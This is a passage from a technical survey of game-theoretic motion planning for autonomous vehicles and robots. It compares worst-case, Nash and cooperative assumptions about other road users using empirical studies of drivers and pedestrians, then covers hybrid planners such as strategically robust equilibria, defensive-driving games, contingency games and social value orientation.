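The lead a worst-case planner requires also depends on the time remaining. Suppose the ego car wants to merge in front, and the other car can accelerate at 3 m/s². In t seconds, the other car can gain ½ · 3 · t² metres on a car that keeps a constant speed. With 3 seconds to go, the ego car needs a lead of 13.5 metres, in addition to the normal gap, to be certain of staying in front. With half a second to go, it needs less than 40 centimetres. A worst-case planner with a 3-second horizon will therefore usually brake early, and the other car will be in front before the required lead shrinks. The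 min-max design of Qi and colleagues had a horizon of only 0.75 seconds, which requires an extra lead of about 84 centimetres, yet it still rarely merged in front. With a longer horizon, it would probably have done so even less often.

Finally, how much an agent loses by being cautious depends on how the other agent responds. When two cyclists each assume the other will do the worst, both swerve and they pass with room to spare. Two equally cautious cars at a crossing both stop, as in the go-or-yield example. A robot in a dense crowd may freeze because it has no free space to swerve into.

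## Which assumption best describes people

A planner that shares the road with people does better if its assumption about them is true. In the head-on meeting, a robot that assumes a walker will minimise the shared cost swerves by 0.4 and expects her to do the same. If she minimises only her own cost, she swerves by 0.3, and they pass closer than the robot planned. At a crossing, the same mistake could cause a crash.

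Evidence about how people typically behave matters less for worst-case planning, whose guarantee is meant to cover the rare driver who does something harmful. But people might plan for the worst themselves, and researchers can test whether they do.

### Early tests on walkers and drivers

For *Understanding Human Avoidance Behavior* (2016), Turnwald, Althoff and colleagues in Munich used motion-capture cameras to record eight people walking past each other in pairs. The walkers followed 17 combinations of start and goal positions, and their paths crossed in 10 of them. For each combination, the researchers built a table of candidate trajectories from the recorded walks. In the simplest version, a trajectory's cost was its length, or infinity if the two walkers would collide.

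They then found the Nash equilibria in each table and measured how closely these resembled the pairs of walks people actually made. In all 17 combinations, the equilibria were significantly closer to the real pairs than the other pairs in the table. A predict-then-plan model, in which each walker expected the other to head for the goal at constant speed, passed this test in only 10.

The test was fairly easy, since many of the other pairs in the table would have collided. It also couldn't distinguish selfish walkers from cooperative ones. When collisions are the only interaction, every Pareto-optimal pair of walks is also a Nash equilibrium, and Turnwald and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. The two sets overlap less when the cost function also penalises closeness. With that function, Pareto-optimal pairs passed in 15 combinations and Nash equilibria in 10. This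 is only weak evidence for cooperation, because the Nash model did worst with that cost function.

Camara, Bellotto and colleagues (2020) raise further objections to such models in *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II*. Each walker picks a whole trajectory at the start and never responds to the other along the way. The researcher also has to know in advance where both walkers are going, which a robot would not know.

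Early tests on drivers were often small. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) compares its model with video of real traffic in two scenes, one with three vehicles and one with four. Sarkar and Czarnecki used far more data in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020). They filmed a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, from a drone, tracked 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians, and compared 25 models of how drivers make decisions when turning.

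All 25 models assume bounded rationality, meaning that people reason only so far and make mistakes. The simplest drivers ignore what others want. They pick either the manoeuvre with the best possible outcome or the one with the best worst case, which is worst-case planning. Other models mix such drivers with some who think one step further and respond to them. In the remaining models, drivers aim for a Nash equilibrium but sometimes miss it. They choose a manoeuvre with a probability proportional to

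exp(−λ · loss),

where the loss is how much worse the manoeuvre is than the equilibrium one, and λ is the driver's precision. At λ = 0 the driver chooses at random, and at a very high λ she almost never errs.

Nash models that allowed for errors fitted best, and models in which drivers planned only for the worst case fitted less well. The best-scoring model was a hybrid in which drivers chose between manoeuvres, such as waiting and turning, by Nash equilibrium, but chose the trajectory for each manoeuvre by its worst case. It scored −267.6 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit on which lower is better. The same model with optimistic trajectory choices scored −264.0, so the data barely show whether drivers choose trajectories pessimistically or optimistically.

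Sarkar and Czarnecki set the weights on progress, gaps and pedestrians by hand, and other weights might have changed the ranking. Their measure may also understate the Nash models' errors, because it counts a driver's action as correct if it belongs to any of a game's equilibria. At a crossing with two equilibria, for example, both going and yielding would be correct. None of the 25 models had drivers minimise a shared cost.

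### A Nash game fitted to 819 vehicles

*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of selfish and cooperative drivers so far. It uses recordings of evening rush-hour traffic at four intersections in Washington, D.C., three of them with traffic lights. Each case is a group of up to six vehicles near an intersection at the same time, typically for about 8 seconds.

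Each driver in the model has a cost for departing from her desired speed and lane, steering and accelerating, following the vehicle ahead too closely, being on course to pass too near crossing traffic within the next 1.5 seconds, and touching another vehicle. Each driver also has ten parameters, including her desired speed, the weights on several of these costs, and a delay in perceiving what others do.

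The researchers estimated these numbers for 819 vehicles by guessing values, solving the game with an iLQ solver, comparing each vehicle's simulated and recorded positions at every instant, and adjusting the values to improve the match. The average error of 1.00 metre is good, but a model with ten adjustable numbers per vehicle should fit well.

They then changed how the vehicles' plans depend on one another and kept the costs, the vehicle dynamics and the solver the same. The independent variant uses predict-then-plan, and the cooperative variant uses joint-cost planning with equal weights. They calibrated each variant separately, so neither used parameters tuned for the Nash game. The variants fitted the 819 vehicles almost as well as the Nash game did, with average errors of 1.03 and 1.05 metres.

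For a fair test, the researchers set aside 96 vehicles that they had not used to fit the models. They gave each vehicle the average numbers of its group, such as vehicles turning left at a traffic light. They also ran a cross-validation on the original 819 vehicles, dividing the cases into ten parts and predicting each part with averages from the other nine. The table gives the average position error in metres.

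| Model | 96 vehicles, end location known | 96 vehicles, only route known | Cross-validation, only route known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 4.33 | 7.42 | 7.45 |
| Independent | 4.41 | 7.79 | 7.78 |
| Cooperative | 4.09 | 7.91 | 7.77 |

When the models were given each vehicle's final position, the cooperative variant had the lowest error, but no difference was significant. When they were given only the route, as they would be in a traffic simulator, the Nash game had the lowest error. On the 96 vehicles, its advantage over both variants was significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.031 against the independent variant and 0.014 against the cooperative one). In the cross-validation, its error was 0.33 metres lower than the independent variant's (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.44) and 0.32 metres lower than the cooperative variant's (0.20 to 0.45).

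As expected, the advantage was larger for the 521 vehicles that had another vehicle to follow or avoid within 20 metres. For them it was 0.47 metres over the independent variant and 0.42 metres over the cooperative one, compared with 0.07 and 0.15 metres for the other 298 vehicles. Khakpour and colleagues conclude that these drivers anticipate each other while pursuing their own objectives.

They also checked that their solver had found equilibria by holding the other vehicles' controls fixed and searching for a lower-cost plan for each vehicle. Where the solver had converged, 93 to 94% of drivers could not cut their own cost by more than 1%. With the independent variant's plans, this was true of only 58 to 60%. The Nash game's advantage was about the same in the cases where every driver passed the 1% test. The search started near the solution, so it could easily miss a better plan with a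 different order of passing. The check also tests the solver, not the drivers, and the researchers say they use the Nash equilibrium to resolve conflicts and don't claim that drivers solve games.

### How small the margin is

An advantage of 0.33 metres is about 4% of the total error of about 7.4 metres. At the 96 vehicles' average speed of 3.2 m/s, a car covers 0.33 metres in a tenth of a second and 7.4 metres in more than 2 seconds. About 90% of the squared error lay along the vehicles' paths, so the models mostly predicted the right path with the wrong timing. The timing was wrong partly because the recordings don't include when the lights changed.

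Other modelling choices changed the error by similar amounts. The 7.42-metre error comes from a version of the game that omits the perception delay, because drivers' delays vary too much for a group average to be useful. Including the average delay raised the error to 7.66 metres. Resetting two cost weights by hand lowered the cross-validation error from 7.45 to 7.29 metres, a drop about half as large as the difference between the Nash and cooperative models.

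When Khakpour and colleagues removed all the cost terms through which vehicles affect one another, the fit to the 521 vehicles with a neighbour became clearly worse, with the error rising from 0.88 to 1.03 metres. But the difference was not significant for the 96 vehicles set aside for testing. That may be too few vehicles to show an effect, or group averages may be too crude. Either way, most of the models' accuracy for a new driver seems to come from information about her route and usual speed.

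The margin over older methods is more impressive. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with hand-written rules, had a cross-validation error of 11.06 metres even after the same kind of calibration. A learned model in which each driver expects all others to keep a constant velocity had an error of 8.38 metres. The cooperative variant also beat both, so much of this gain comes from the model of the individual driver rather than the Nash assumption.

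The recordings also contain few encounters like the go-or-yield crossing. Of the 819 vehicles, 703 were at intersections with traffic lights, which often determine who goes first. Among the 96 test vehicles, the researchers could study 35 pairs in which one car followed another, but only 8 in which one waited for a gap to cross. The game predicted the right order of passing in 7 of those 8 when it was given where the vehicles would end up.

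### When the encounters get tighter

To test the calibrated drivers in closer encounters, the researchers took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles on crossing or merging routes and shifted one vehicle in time so that both would reach the conflict point within 2 seconds of each other. This gave 93 scenarios. The game controlled both vehicles and replanned every half second, and the vehicles collided in 43% of the scenarios.

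The model crashed in 43% of close encounters, far more often than real drivers do, because its data contained almost no close encounters. The penalty for being on course for a near miss only becomes large when the predicted distance falls to about 3 metres, and crossing vehicles in the recordings typically stayed 9 to 13 metres apart. As a result, for 71% of the vehicles with crossing traffic nearby, the researchers could vary the penalty's weight over its whole range, from 10 to 1,000, without making the fit noticeably worse.

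In the tight scenarios, raising the same weight from 100 to 1,000 cut collisions to 12%, and the vehicles braked more gently because they adjusted earlier. The remaining collisions happened because the penalty for contact had an upper limit, so a driver already very close to the other vehicle was penalized less for hitting it than for braking. A much stiffer penalty, shaped to the vehicles' rectangular outlines, removed all the collisions.

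These fixes make the simulator safer, but Khakpour and colleagues chose them to meet safety and comfort targets rather than learning them from drivers. The study therefore supports the Nash assumption mainly in ordinary traffic, where vehicles keep well apart. It provides little evidence about close encounters, where a planner most needs to know what the other driver will do.

### Pedestrians who play chicken

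In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) created such encounters on purpose. They wanted a remedy for one form of the freezing robot problem, in which pedestrians learn that a vehicle always yields and keep stepping in front of it. Their vehicle uses Sequential Chicken, a model that Fox and others proposed in 2018, and sometimes does not yield.

The model divides both paths into boxes. The vehicle is y boxes from the crossing point and the pedestrian is x boxes from it. In each round, both simultaneously choose to move slow (one box) or fast (two boxes). If both end up in the last two boxes (numbered 0 and 1), they collide, and each has a cost of C. All costs are in seconds, so C is the delay a person would accept to avoid the collision.

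The expected costs V(y, x) depend on the four positions that can follow:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle slow | V(y − 1, x − 1) | V(y − 1, x − 2) |
| Vehicle fast | V(y − 2, x − 1) | V(y − 2, x − 2) |

The solver treats this table as a small game, finds its Nash equilibrium, and uses the resulting costs as V(y, x). It starts with positions next to the crossing point, where the outcome is known, and works outwards. While the two agents are equally far from it, both choose at random in the equilibrium. Once only one of them slows, the other passes first.

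Suppose both are three boxes away. If both go fast, they land in box 1 and collide. If both go slow, they land in box 2, from which either speed takes them into the collision boxes. They avoid each other only by choosing differently. Let h be the delay from yielding and q the probability that the other yields. Going costs (1 − q)C on average and yielding costs qC + (1 − q)h, and these are equal when

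q = (C − h) / (2C − h).

With h = 0.5 seconds, q is 45% for C = 3 and 49.9% for C = 100. However bad a collision is, each player yields at most half the time in this last round, and they collide about half the time. The players avoid most collisions in the model because they nearly always settle who yields in an earlier round. If each yielded with probability 0.3 in every round, a round would leave them tied with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. The chance that they were still tied after ten rounds would be 0.4%.

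Earlier experiments had fitted this model to people playing it as a board game, acting it out on foot in a laboratory and meeting virtual cars. Soni and Fox were the first to test it with a real automated vehicle. Each of 27 people crossed its path 20 times. The vehicle carried a safety operator, moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, and used a collision cost of 100 seconds based on the earlier studies. To slow the pedestrians by a similar proportion, the researchers had them step on every floor tile, which cut their speed to less than a third of normal.

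The recordings contain 5,773 data points, of which 572 were conflict states, where the pedestrian and vehicle would have collided at their current speeds. Pedestrians ended up going first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. The operator started the vehicle closer after each trial where the pedestrian went first and further away after each trial where the vehicle did. This pushes the split towards even, so it doesn't show who would go first on a street.

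The chance that a pedestrian had already yielded rose from about zero at 4 metres from the crossing point to nearly one close to it. The model matched this curve well when its collision cost was 3 seconds. It failed below 1 metre, where it predicted that people would yield half the time but nearly all of them did, though few encounters reached that distance.

The vehicle moved at 0.2 m/s and would hardly have hurt anyone, and the pedestrians knew that the operator could stop it, so their apparent willingness to be hit to save 3 seconds would not extend to a car at normal speed. The operator made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved all said afterwards that they had been testing him and would not otherwise have behaved so aggressively. Soni and Fox also suggest that the 3-second figure partly reflects the discomfort of having a vehicle so close, because the model counts a near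 miss as a collision when both are in the same box. If so, a vehicle could discourage people from stepping out by invading their personal space a little, without any real risk of hitting them.

The gap between 3 and 100 seconds is another problem for the Nash interpretation. In a mixed equilibrium, each side's chance of yielding depends on the other side's costs, as at the go-or-yield crossing, so pedestrians who played the equilibrium against this vehicle should have yielded as the model predicts for a cost of 100. If their own cost really was 3, they should not have yielded at all in the last round, because against a vehicle that yields 49.9% of the time, the average cost is 1.50 seconds for going and 1.75 for yielding. The pedestrians can't have known the vehicle's strategy exactly, but they did not play a best response to it.

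A simpler explanation might fit equally well. If each person slows down at some comfortable distance from the vehicle, and this distance varies between people and occasions, the share who have yielded will also rise smoothly as they get closer. Soni and Fox fitted only their own model, but they acknowledge that other models may fit better and have published the data so that people can test them.

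### Different assumptions, same trajectory

Even perfect recordings would leave some of these questions open. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) describes a pedestrian who keeps walking steadily over a crossing while a car turns towards her. She may not have noticed the car, or she may have noticed it and worked out that its driver will stop if she doesn't react. Her trajectory is the same in both cases, although only the second involves good strategic reasoning.

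Reaction times don't show which assumption best describes drivers either. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 12,000 encounters in six datasets of real traffic. Depending on the dataset and type of encounter, both vehicles changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other in 34 to 59% of cases, which resembles a game with simultaneous moves. In 34 to 55%, one clearly changed first, as in a leader-follower game. But two drivers who brake together may both be reacting to a traffic light. Li and colleagues warn that timing doesn't establish what drivers want, what strategies they use or whether they are in equilibrium.

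The unknown cost weights are a deeper problem. Suppose an observer sees two people in the head-on meeting swerve by 0.4 each, and that each has the cost

J_i = x_i² + w(1 − x1 − x2)²,

where w is how much they mind passing too close. Joint-cost planning with w = 1 gives a swerve of 0.4, as before. At the Nash equilibrium the swerve is w/(1 + 2w), which is 0.4 if w = 2. A worst-case planner who fears that the other will steer 0.5 towards her swerves by 1.5w/(1 + w), which is 0.4 if w is about 0.36. The observer can't tell whether these people are cooperative, selfish and rather sensitive to closeness, or fearful and not very sensitive to it.

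More encounters would help identify a worst-case planner, for instance if the other person's abilities changed, but they may never distinguish a cooperative planner from a Nash planner. When both agents in every pair mind closeness equally, the potential that yields a Nash equilibrium is the same as the joint cost, except that it counts each pair's closeness cost once instead of twice. Doubling the closeness weight in the Nash game therefore makes the two functions identical, in any situation and with any number of agents, so cooperative people move exactly like selfish people who mind closeness twice as much.

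The Nash and cooperative assumptions make different predictions when closeness bothers one agent more than the other. In the model of Khakpour and colleagues, this happens whenever one car follows another, because only the driver behind has a cost for following too closely. A selfish driver in front ignores that cost, while a cooperative one would speed up a little to reduce it. Drivers in crossing traffic share the near-miss cost much more evenly, and that cost rarely applied in the recordings. Much of the Nash game's advantage over the cooperative variant may therefore come from drivers who don't speed up for the car behind them, and little of it from how drivers decide who goes first at a crossing.

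## Planners that lie between the three

A planner can use more than one assumption. The switching controller described earlier changes assumptions as an encounter develops, and a safety filter adds a worst-case check to an ordinary planner. The planners below blend assumptions within one calculation, and each has an adjustable number that sets the balance between them.

| Method | Adjustable number | At zero | At the other end |
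|---|---|---|---|
| Strategically robust equilibrium | ε, how far others may stray from the equilibrium | Nash equilibrium | worst-case planning |
| Defensive-driving game | T_adv, how long others stay hostile | Nash equilibrium | others hostile throughout |
| Contingency game | t_b, when the ego agent learns what others intend | a separate plan for each intention | one plan for all intentions |
| Social value orientation | φ, an angle that sets the weight on others' costs | Nash equilibrium of selfish agents | at 45°, everyone minimises the shared cost |

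### Guarding against small departures from equilibrium

A Nash planner trusts the other agents to play their part of the equilibrium exactly, and a worst-case planner doesn't trust them at all. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, propose an equilibrium in which each agent prepares for the worst behaviour within a distance ε of what it expects. They use payoffs, which agents try to make large, instead of costs. A strategically robust equilibrium is a set of strategies p_1∗, …, p_N∗ such that, for every agent i,

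p_i∗ maximises, over p_i, the minimum of U_i(p_i, σ) over all σ with W(σ, p_−i∗) ≤ ε.

Here p_i gives the probability of each of agent i's actions, σ is any distribution of the others' actions, and U_i is agent i's average payoff. W is the optimal-transport distance, which measures how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. If all actions are a distance of 1 apart, ε = 0.1 means the others may shift 10% of their probability to different actions. These shifts may be correlated, so the definition covers two neighbours who go wrong at the same moment.

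In the main example, a father and daughter want to cross a street as an automated vehicle approaches. Dörfler (2026) gives the payoffs, listing the vehicle's first, in slides also titled *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*.

| | Family waits | Family crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle maintains speed | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
| Vehicle decelerates | 9, −1 | −5, −10 |
| Vehicle stops | 0, −1 | 0, 10 |

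With ε = 0 there are three Nash equilibria. In the first, the vehicle maintains its speed and the family waits. In the second, the vehicle stops and the family crosses. In the third, both choose at random, with the vehicle decelerating 55% of the time and otherwise stopping, and the family crossing 64% of the time.

Suppose the vehicle expects the family to wait but allows for a probability ε that it crosses. The vehicle's average payoff is 10 − 60ε if it maintains its speed, 9 − 14ε if it decelerates and 0 if it stops. Maintaining speed is best up to ε = 1/46 (about 0.02), decelerating is best from there to 9/14 (about 0.64), and stopping is best beyond that. If the family expects the vehicle to stop but allows for a probability ε that it drives on, the family's average payoff is 10 − 110ε for crossing and −1 for waiting, so waiting is better once ε exceeds 0.1.

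Lanzetti and colleagues computed the equilibria numerically and found almost the same thresholds.

| ε | Strategically robust equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0 | maintain and wait; stop and cross; one random |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | decelerate and wait; stop and cross; one random |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | decelerate and wait |
| 0.66 and above | stop and wait, as under full worst-case planning |

Neither Nash planning nor worst-case planning can produce "decelerate and wait", which is what a sensible driver might do. The vehicle gains 1 by maintaining speed if the family is certain to wait, but has to stop if the family might do anything. If one family in ten crosses unexpectedly, decelerating scores 7.6 on average, compared with 4 for maintaining speed and 0 for stopping.

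Decelerating is the best choice over a wide range of ε because the collisions in this table are mild. If both of the vehicle's collision payoffs were 100 times worse, it would decelerate only for ε between about 0.0002 and 0.018 and would stop for larger ε.

At the go-or-yield crossing, a little caution can also determine which car goes first. B has less to lose by waiting, so it gives up going first once it allows for a 2% chance that A goes anyway. A does so only at about 5%. For ε between about 2% and 4%, A going first is the only strategically robust equilibrium. Above 5%, each car yields about 99% of the time. With a crash penalty of 100,000 instead of 100, these limits shrink about a thousandfold, and almost any ε an engineer might choose would make both cars yield.

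Caution can even leave both agents better off, an effect that Lanzetti and colleagues call "coordination via robustification". It appears in the head-on meeting if each agent allows for the other's swerve to differ from the expected one by up to ε, measured as a root-mean-square difference. Agent 1 then minimises

x1² + (1 − x1 − x2 + ε)²,

and for ε up to 0.5 both agents swerve by (1 + ε)/3. With ε = 0.2 each swerves by 0.4, which is exactly the joint plan, and each agent's cost falls from 0.222 to 0.20. Neither agent cares about the other's cost. Each swerves further only to protect itself. Beyond ε = 0.4 the extra swerving costs more than it saves, and both agents are worse off than at the Nash equilibrium.

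### Why such an equilibrium exists and how to compute it

For each possible σ, an agent's average payoff is a linear function of its own probabilities. The payoff it can guarantee is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave and has no separate peaks. The set of departures that the agent guards against also shifts gradually as the equilibrium at its centre shifts. Lanzetti and colleagues use these two facts to apply a fixed-point theorem, which shows that some set of strategies is a robust best response to itself. They assume only the conditions that guarantee a mixed Nash equilibrium: either each agent has finitely many actions, or its actions form a closed and bounded set and payoffs vary continuously.

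The theorem assumes that each agent's set of actions is fixed, so it doesn't cover the rule in motion planning that two cars may not occupy the same space. To apply the theorem, a planner would have to replace that rule with a penalty.

Computing the equilibrium looks difficult because every agent guards against infinitely many distributions. Duality, a standard tool of optimisation, removes them. It replaces the limit ε with a price λ that an imaginary adversary pays for each unit of distance by which it changes the others' actions. For the decelerating vehicle, the guaranteed payoff becomes the maximum over λ of

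−λε + min(9, −5 + λ).

The adversary can leave the family waiting, for a payoff of 9, or make it cross and incur a penalty of λ. The maximum is at λ = 14 and equals 9 − 14ε, as before. Each agent can therefore find its best strategy and its λ with a single linear program. For two agents, combining the optimality conditions of both programs gives a linear complementarity problem, the kind that solvers already handle for Nash equilibria.

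Lanzetti and colleagues prove that finding an approximate strategically robust equilibrium belongs to PPAD, so in complexity terms it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. It can still take longer in practice, because each agent's program has one inequality for every pair of actions the others might take. A neighbour with 100 candidate trajectories adds 10,000 inequalities.

The designer chooses ε and the distances between actions. In the basic version all agents share the same ε, but a vehicle cannot make a family on the kerb adopt its value. The designer also gives up the main attraction of worst-case planning, a guarantee for each encounter. With ε = 0.1, the decelerating vehicle is guaranteed an average of at least 7.6 if no more than one family in ten crosses, but it still gets −5 in an encounter where a family crosses.

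The evidence so far comes from calculated examples, including routing and market games, not from tests with moving vehicles. Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would decelerate in their game, but they present no observations of drivers. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, which compares four game-theoretic models, concludes that drivers and pedestrians do not follow the Nash equilibrium. A robust alternative could therefore describe their behavior better, but this finding does not show that people use the one proposed here. The pedestrian game also still has several equilibria when ε is below 0.11. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, avoid that problem with a related equilibrium for risk-averse agents who make mistakes. This equilibrium is unique,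 but they developed it for machine learning, not for vehicles.

### Hostile at first, cooperative afterwards

A driver who glances at a phone is dangerous for a few seconds and then looks up. Chiu and colleagues build this into the game by giving every other agent a cost that changes at a time T_adv:

J_i = ∫ g_adv,i dt from 0 to T_adv + ∫ g_coop,i dt from T_adv to T.

During the hostile phase, g_adv includes the squared distance to the ego car, so the other agent tries to get close. Afterwards, g_coop penalises the other agent for being too close. The ego car computes a feedback Nash equilibrium of the whole game and replans as it drives. Only the ego car has a hard constraint to keep a minimum distance, so it cannot rely on the others for its safety.

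The earlier merging example shows roughly how much caution this removes. There, the ego car needed a lead of 13.5 metres over a driver who might accelerate for 3 seconds. If the driver instead accelerates at 3 m/s² for only 1 second and then brakes at the same rate until the speeds match again, she gains 1.5 metres in each of the two seconds, so a lead of 3 metres is enough.

Chiu and colleagues simulated two encounters with a planning horizon of 15 seconds. In one, the ego car meets an oncoming car on a two-lane road. With no hostile phase (T_adv = 0), it hardly leaves the middle of its lane, because its planner assumes the other car will swerve if necessary. With a hostile phase of 5 seconds, it moves outward early. This small move stops the imagined attacker from attempting a collision, because none could happen before the hostile phase ends. In the other encounter, an oncoming car turns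 left across the ego car's path while a pedestrian crosses the road. A hostile phase of 1 second is enough to make the ego car swerve to the right. Each game took less than 0.75 seconds to solve on a laptop.

The designer sets T_adv in advance. Chiu and colleagues suggest the largest value that keeps the plan close to the one with no hostile phase. This makes the planner as cautious as it can be within that limit, but the value isn't based on how long drivers are actually distracted. Measuring how long drivers look away from the road would give a better-founded value. Chiu and colleagues also propose having the ego car use a longer hostile phase for drivers who are behaving badly, or placing the phase at the end of the horizon, for example when approaching a junction where someone might run a red light.

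The method does not provide the guarantee of worst-case planning, even within the hostile phase, because the imagined attacker still weighs getting close against its own costs and the solver finds only a local equilibrium. The hostile phase also restarts with every new plan, so even if a driver never looks up, the planner always assumes they will recover within the next T_adv seconds. Chiu and colleagues had not yet tested the method on a physical car or with human drivers.

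### Keeping several intentions open

The ego agent is often unsure which of a few things another driver intends to do. Suppose A can't tell whether B will go at the crossing. Going costs A nothing if B yields and 100 if B goes, and yielding now costs 4. A could also slow down slightly at a cost of 1, watch B for a second, and then carry on at no further cost if B yields or stop at a further cost of 4 if B goes. If B goes with probability p, the expected cost is 100p for going, 4 for yielding now, and 1 + 4p for slowing down to watch. Slowing down has the lowest expected cost when p is between about 1% and 75%.

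A contingency game computes such plans for whole trajectories. Let θ stand for a hypothesis about what the others intend and p(θ) for its probability. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, the ego agent solves

minimise Σ_θ p(θ) J(u_θ, v_θ), with u_θ(τ) the same for every θ at all times τ before t_b.

The ego agent prepares a plan u_θ for every hypothesis θ, but all the plans begin with the same actions until the branching time t_b, when it expects to know which hypothesis is true. The other agents' plans v_θ are best responses under each hypothesis, so the ego agent still counts on their reactions.

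In a Bayesian game, every agent is uncertain about the others. Each agent has several possible types, such as a driver in a hurry and a patient one, and each type follows the plan that is best for it on average over the other agents' possible types. Huang and colleagues assume that all agents assign the same probabilities to these types, reasoning that they have all watched the same traffic. This assumption would not hold for a driver whose view is blocked by a truck.

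The designer chooses t_b and the list of hypotheses, and a prediction program supplies the probabilities. If t_b is too early, the plan relies on knowledge the ego agent won't have yet. If it is too late, the ego agent has to follow one plan that fits every hypothesis for longer than necessary. Huang and colleagues set t_b to half a second in one overtaking test.

How much safety remains depends on whether the planner treats a collision as a cost or as a forbidden outcome. If it is a cost, a collision under an unlikely hypothesis counts for little, which is why A goes when p is below 1%. Zheng and colleagues hold that while an intention remains unknown, the planner must keep a safe continuation for each possibility, however unlikely. They give 95% as an example of a threshold above which a planner might treat an intention as known. At that threshold, even a calibrated prediction would be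 wrong once in 20 cases, which is far too often if a wrong guess means a crash. They also describe contingencies as "known unknowns", which means the plan has no branch for a behaviour that nobody listed.

Huang and colleagues compared the Bayesian game with a planner that acts on the single most likely intention, in 500 simulated runs of a crossing and 500 of a merge. They ran both planners with fixed probabilities and with probabilities updated from the other cars' motion. The table gives the average closest distance to another car.

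| Planner | Crossing | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely intention, fixed probabilities | 2.39 m | 2.12 m |
| Most likely intention, updated | 2.87 m | 2.20 m |
| Bayesian game, fixed probabilities | 2.83 m | 2.35 m |
| Bayesian game, updated | 2.95 m | 2.32 m |

At the crossing, watching the other cars helped about as much as solving the more complicated Bayesian game. The game made more of a difference in merging. Its advantage is clearest when the evidence about other cars' intentions is evenly balanced. In one crossing, two cars were each 51% likely to slow down. The planner that assumed each car would follow its more likely intention drove in front of both and crashed when neither slowed down.

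The simulation favored the Bayesian planner, which was given the true probabilities and faced cars that followed an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues also ran small robots through a merge and a crossing without collisions, planning in about 0.05 seconds. These tests provide only modest evidence beyond simulation, because the ego robot's reference speed was 0.15 m/s, cameras tracked every robot, and no person took part.

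An earlier contingency solver took 0.28 seconds with two hypotheses and 22.8 seconds with ten. Huang and colleagues show that the contingency game can also be a potential game, and their parallel solver took 0.06 seconds with ten hypotheses.

### Correcting a forecast with a game

Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, combine a learned forecast with iterated best response. Their planner, BIBeR, keeps several possible trajectories for each neighbour but doesn't branch its own plan. A neural network proposes five trajectories for every neighbour, with probabilities, and a rule-based program proposes 128 for the ego car. All of them cover 4 seconds. The agents then take turns to adjust the weights on their own trajectories:

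new weight = old weight × exp(c · R),

where R is a reward for progress and comfort, with penalties for coming close to the trajectories that the others currently favour. After ten rounds the ego car takes its best-weighted trajectory.

The number c sets the balance between the original forecast and the game. For each neighbour, it is the probability that the game fits that driver's recent motion better than the forecast does, and the planner updates it by Bayes' rule as it drives. "Bayesian" in the planner's name refers to this estimate, not to a Bayesian game. If one trajectory's reward is 1 higher than another's in every round, then with c = 1 its relative weight grows about 22,000-fold over ten rounds. With c = 0.1 it grows only 2.7-fold, so the planner mostly keeps to the forecast. BIBeR therefore moves between predict-then-plan and an approximate Nash equilibrium without anyone setting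 c by hand, though the designer still chooses the rewards and how much random variation in motion to expect. Because it stops after a fixed number of rounds, it is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. When c is low, the planner relies on the forecast rather than preparing for the worst case.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested BIBeR in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded driving. A learned model that imitates human drivers controlled the surrounding traffic. The fairest comparison is with SPDM, which supplies BIBeR's 128 proposals but assumes that every other agent keeps a constant velocity. Higher scores are better.

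| Benchmark | SPDM | BIBeR |
|---|---|---|
| Val14, a broad mix of situations | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| Test14-random, randomly chosen situations | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| Test14-hard, difficult situations | 75.0 | 75.7 |
| interPlan, lane changes | 63.4 | 70.0 |

Reasoning about reactions clearly improved performance in lane changes, slightly reduced it in ordinary driving, and made almost no difference in the difficult mixed set. The lane-change result comes from only 30 scenarios. Against simpler simulated drivers, a version of BIBeR that first used constant-velocity forecasts to discard some proposals scored 84.5 on lane changes, barely above SPDM's 84.1.

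In the tests, all of which were simulations, switching on the confidence estimate improved the score for time to collision, as its designers intended. The improvement was largest in lane changes, and the other scores showed no consistent effect. BIBeR did worse when it started from a network that forecasts all the cars jointly, scoring 70.9 instead of 79.6 on the difficult set against the simpler drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that a joint forecast already fixes how the cars will resolve their conflict, which leaves the planner less room to choose a resolution that suits the ego car.

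### Giving weight to the other's cost

Social value orientation, a measure that psychologists use for how much people care about others' outcomes, connects Nash planning to joint-cost planning. It describes each agent by an angle φ. In the usual formula for two agents, agent i minimises

cos φ_i · J_i + sin φ_i · J_j.

At 0° an agent considers only its own cost, at 45° it weighs both agents' costs equally, and at 90° it considers only the other agent's cost. Kessler's cooperation factor serves a similar purpose within a single joint plan. In this planner, by contrast, each agent has its own angle, and the planner looks for a Nash equilibrium under the modified costs.

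If both agents in the head-on meeting have the same angle, each swerves by

x = k / (1 + 2k), with k = 1 + tan φ.

This gives a swerve of 1/3 at 0°, which is the Nash equilibrium, and 0.4 at 45°, which is the joint plan. More altruism than that raises each agent's own cost. At 80° each agent swerves by 0.465 and its own cost is 0.221, almost as high as when both are selfish.

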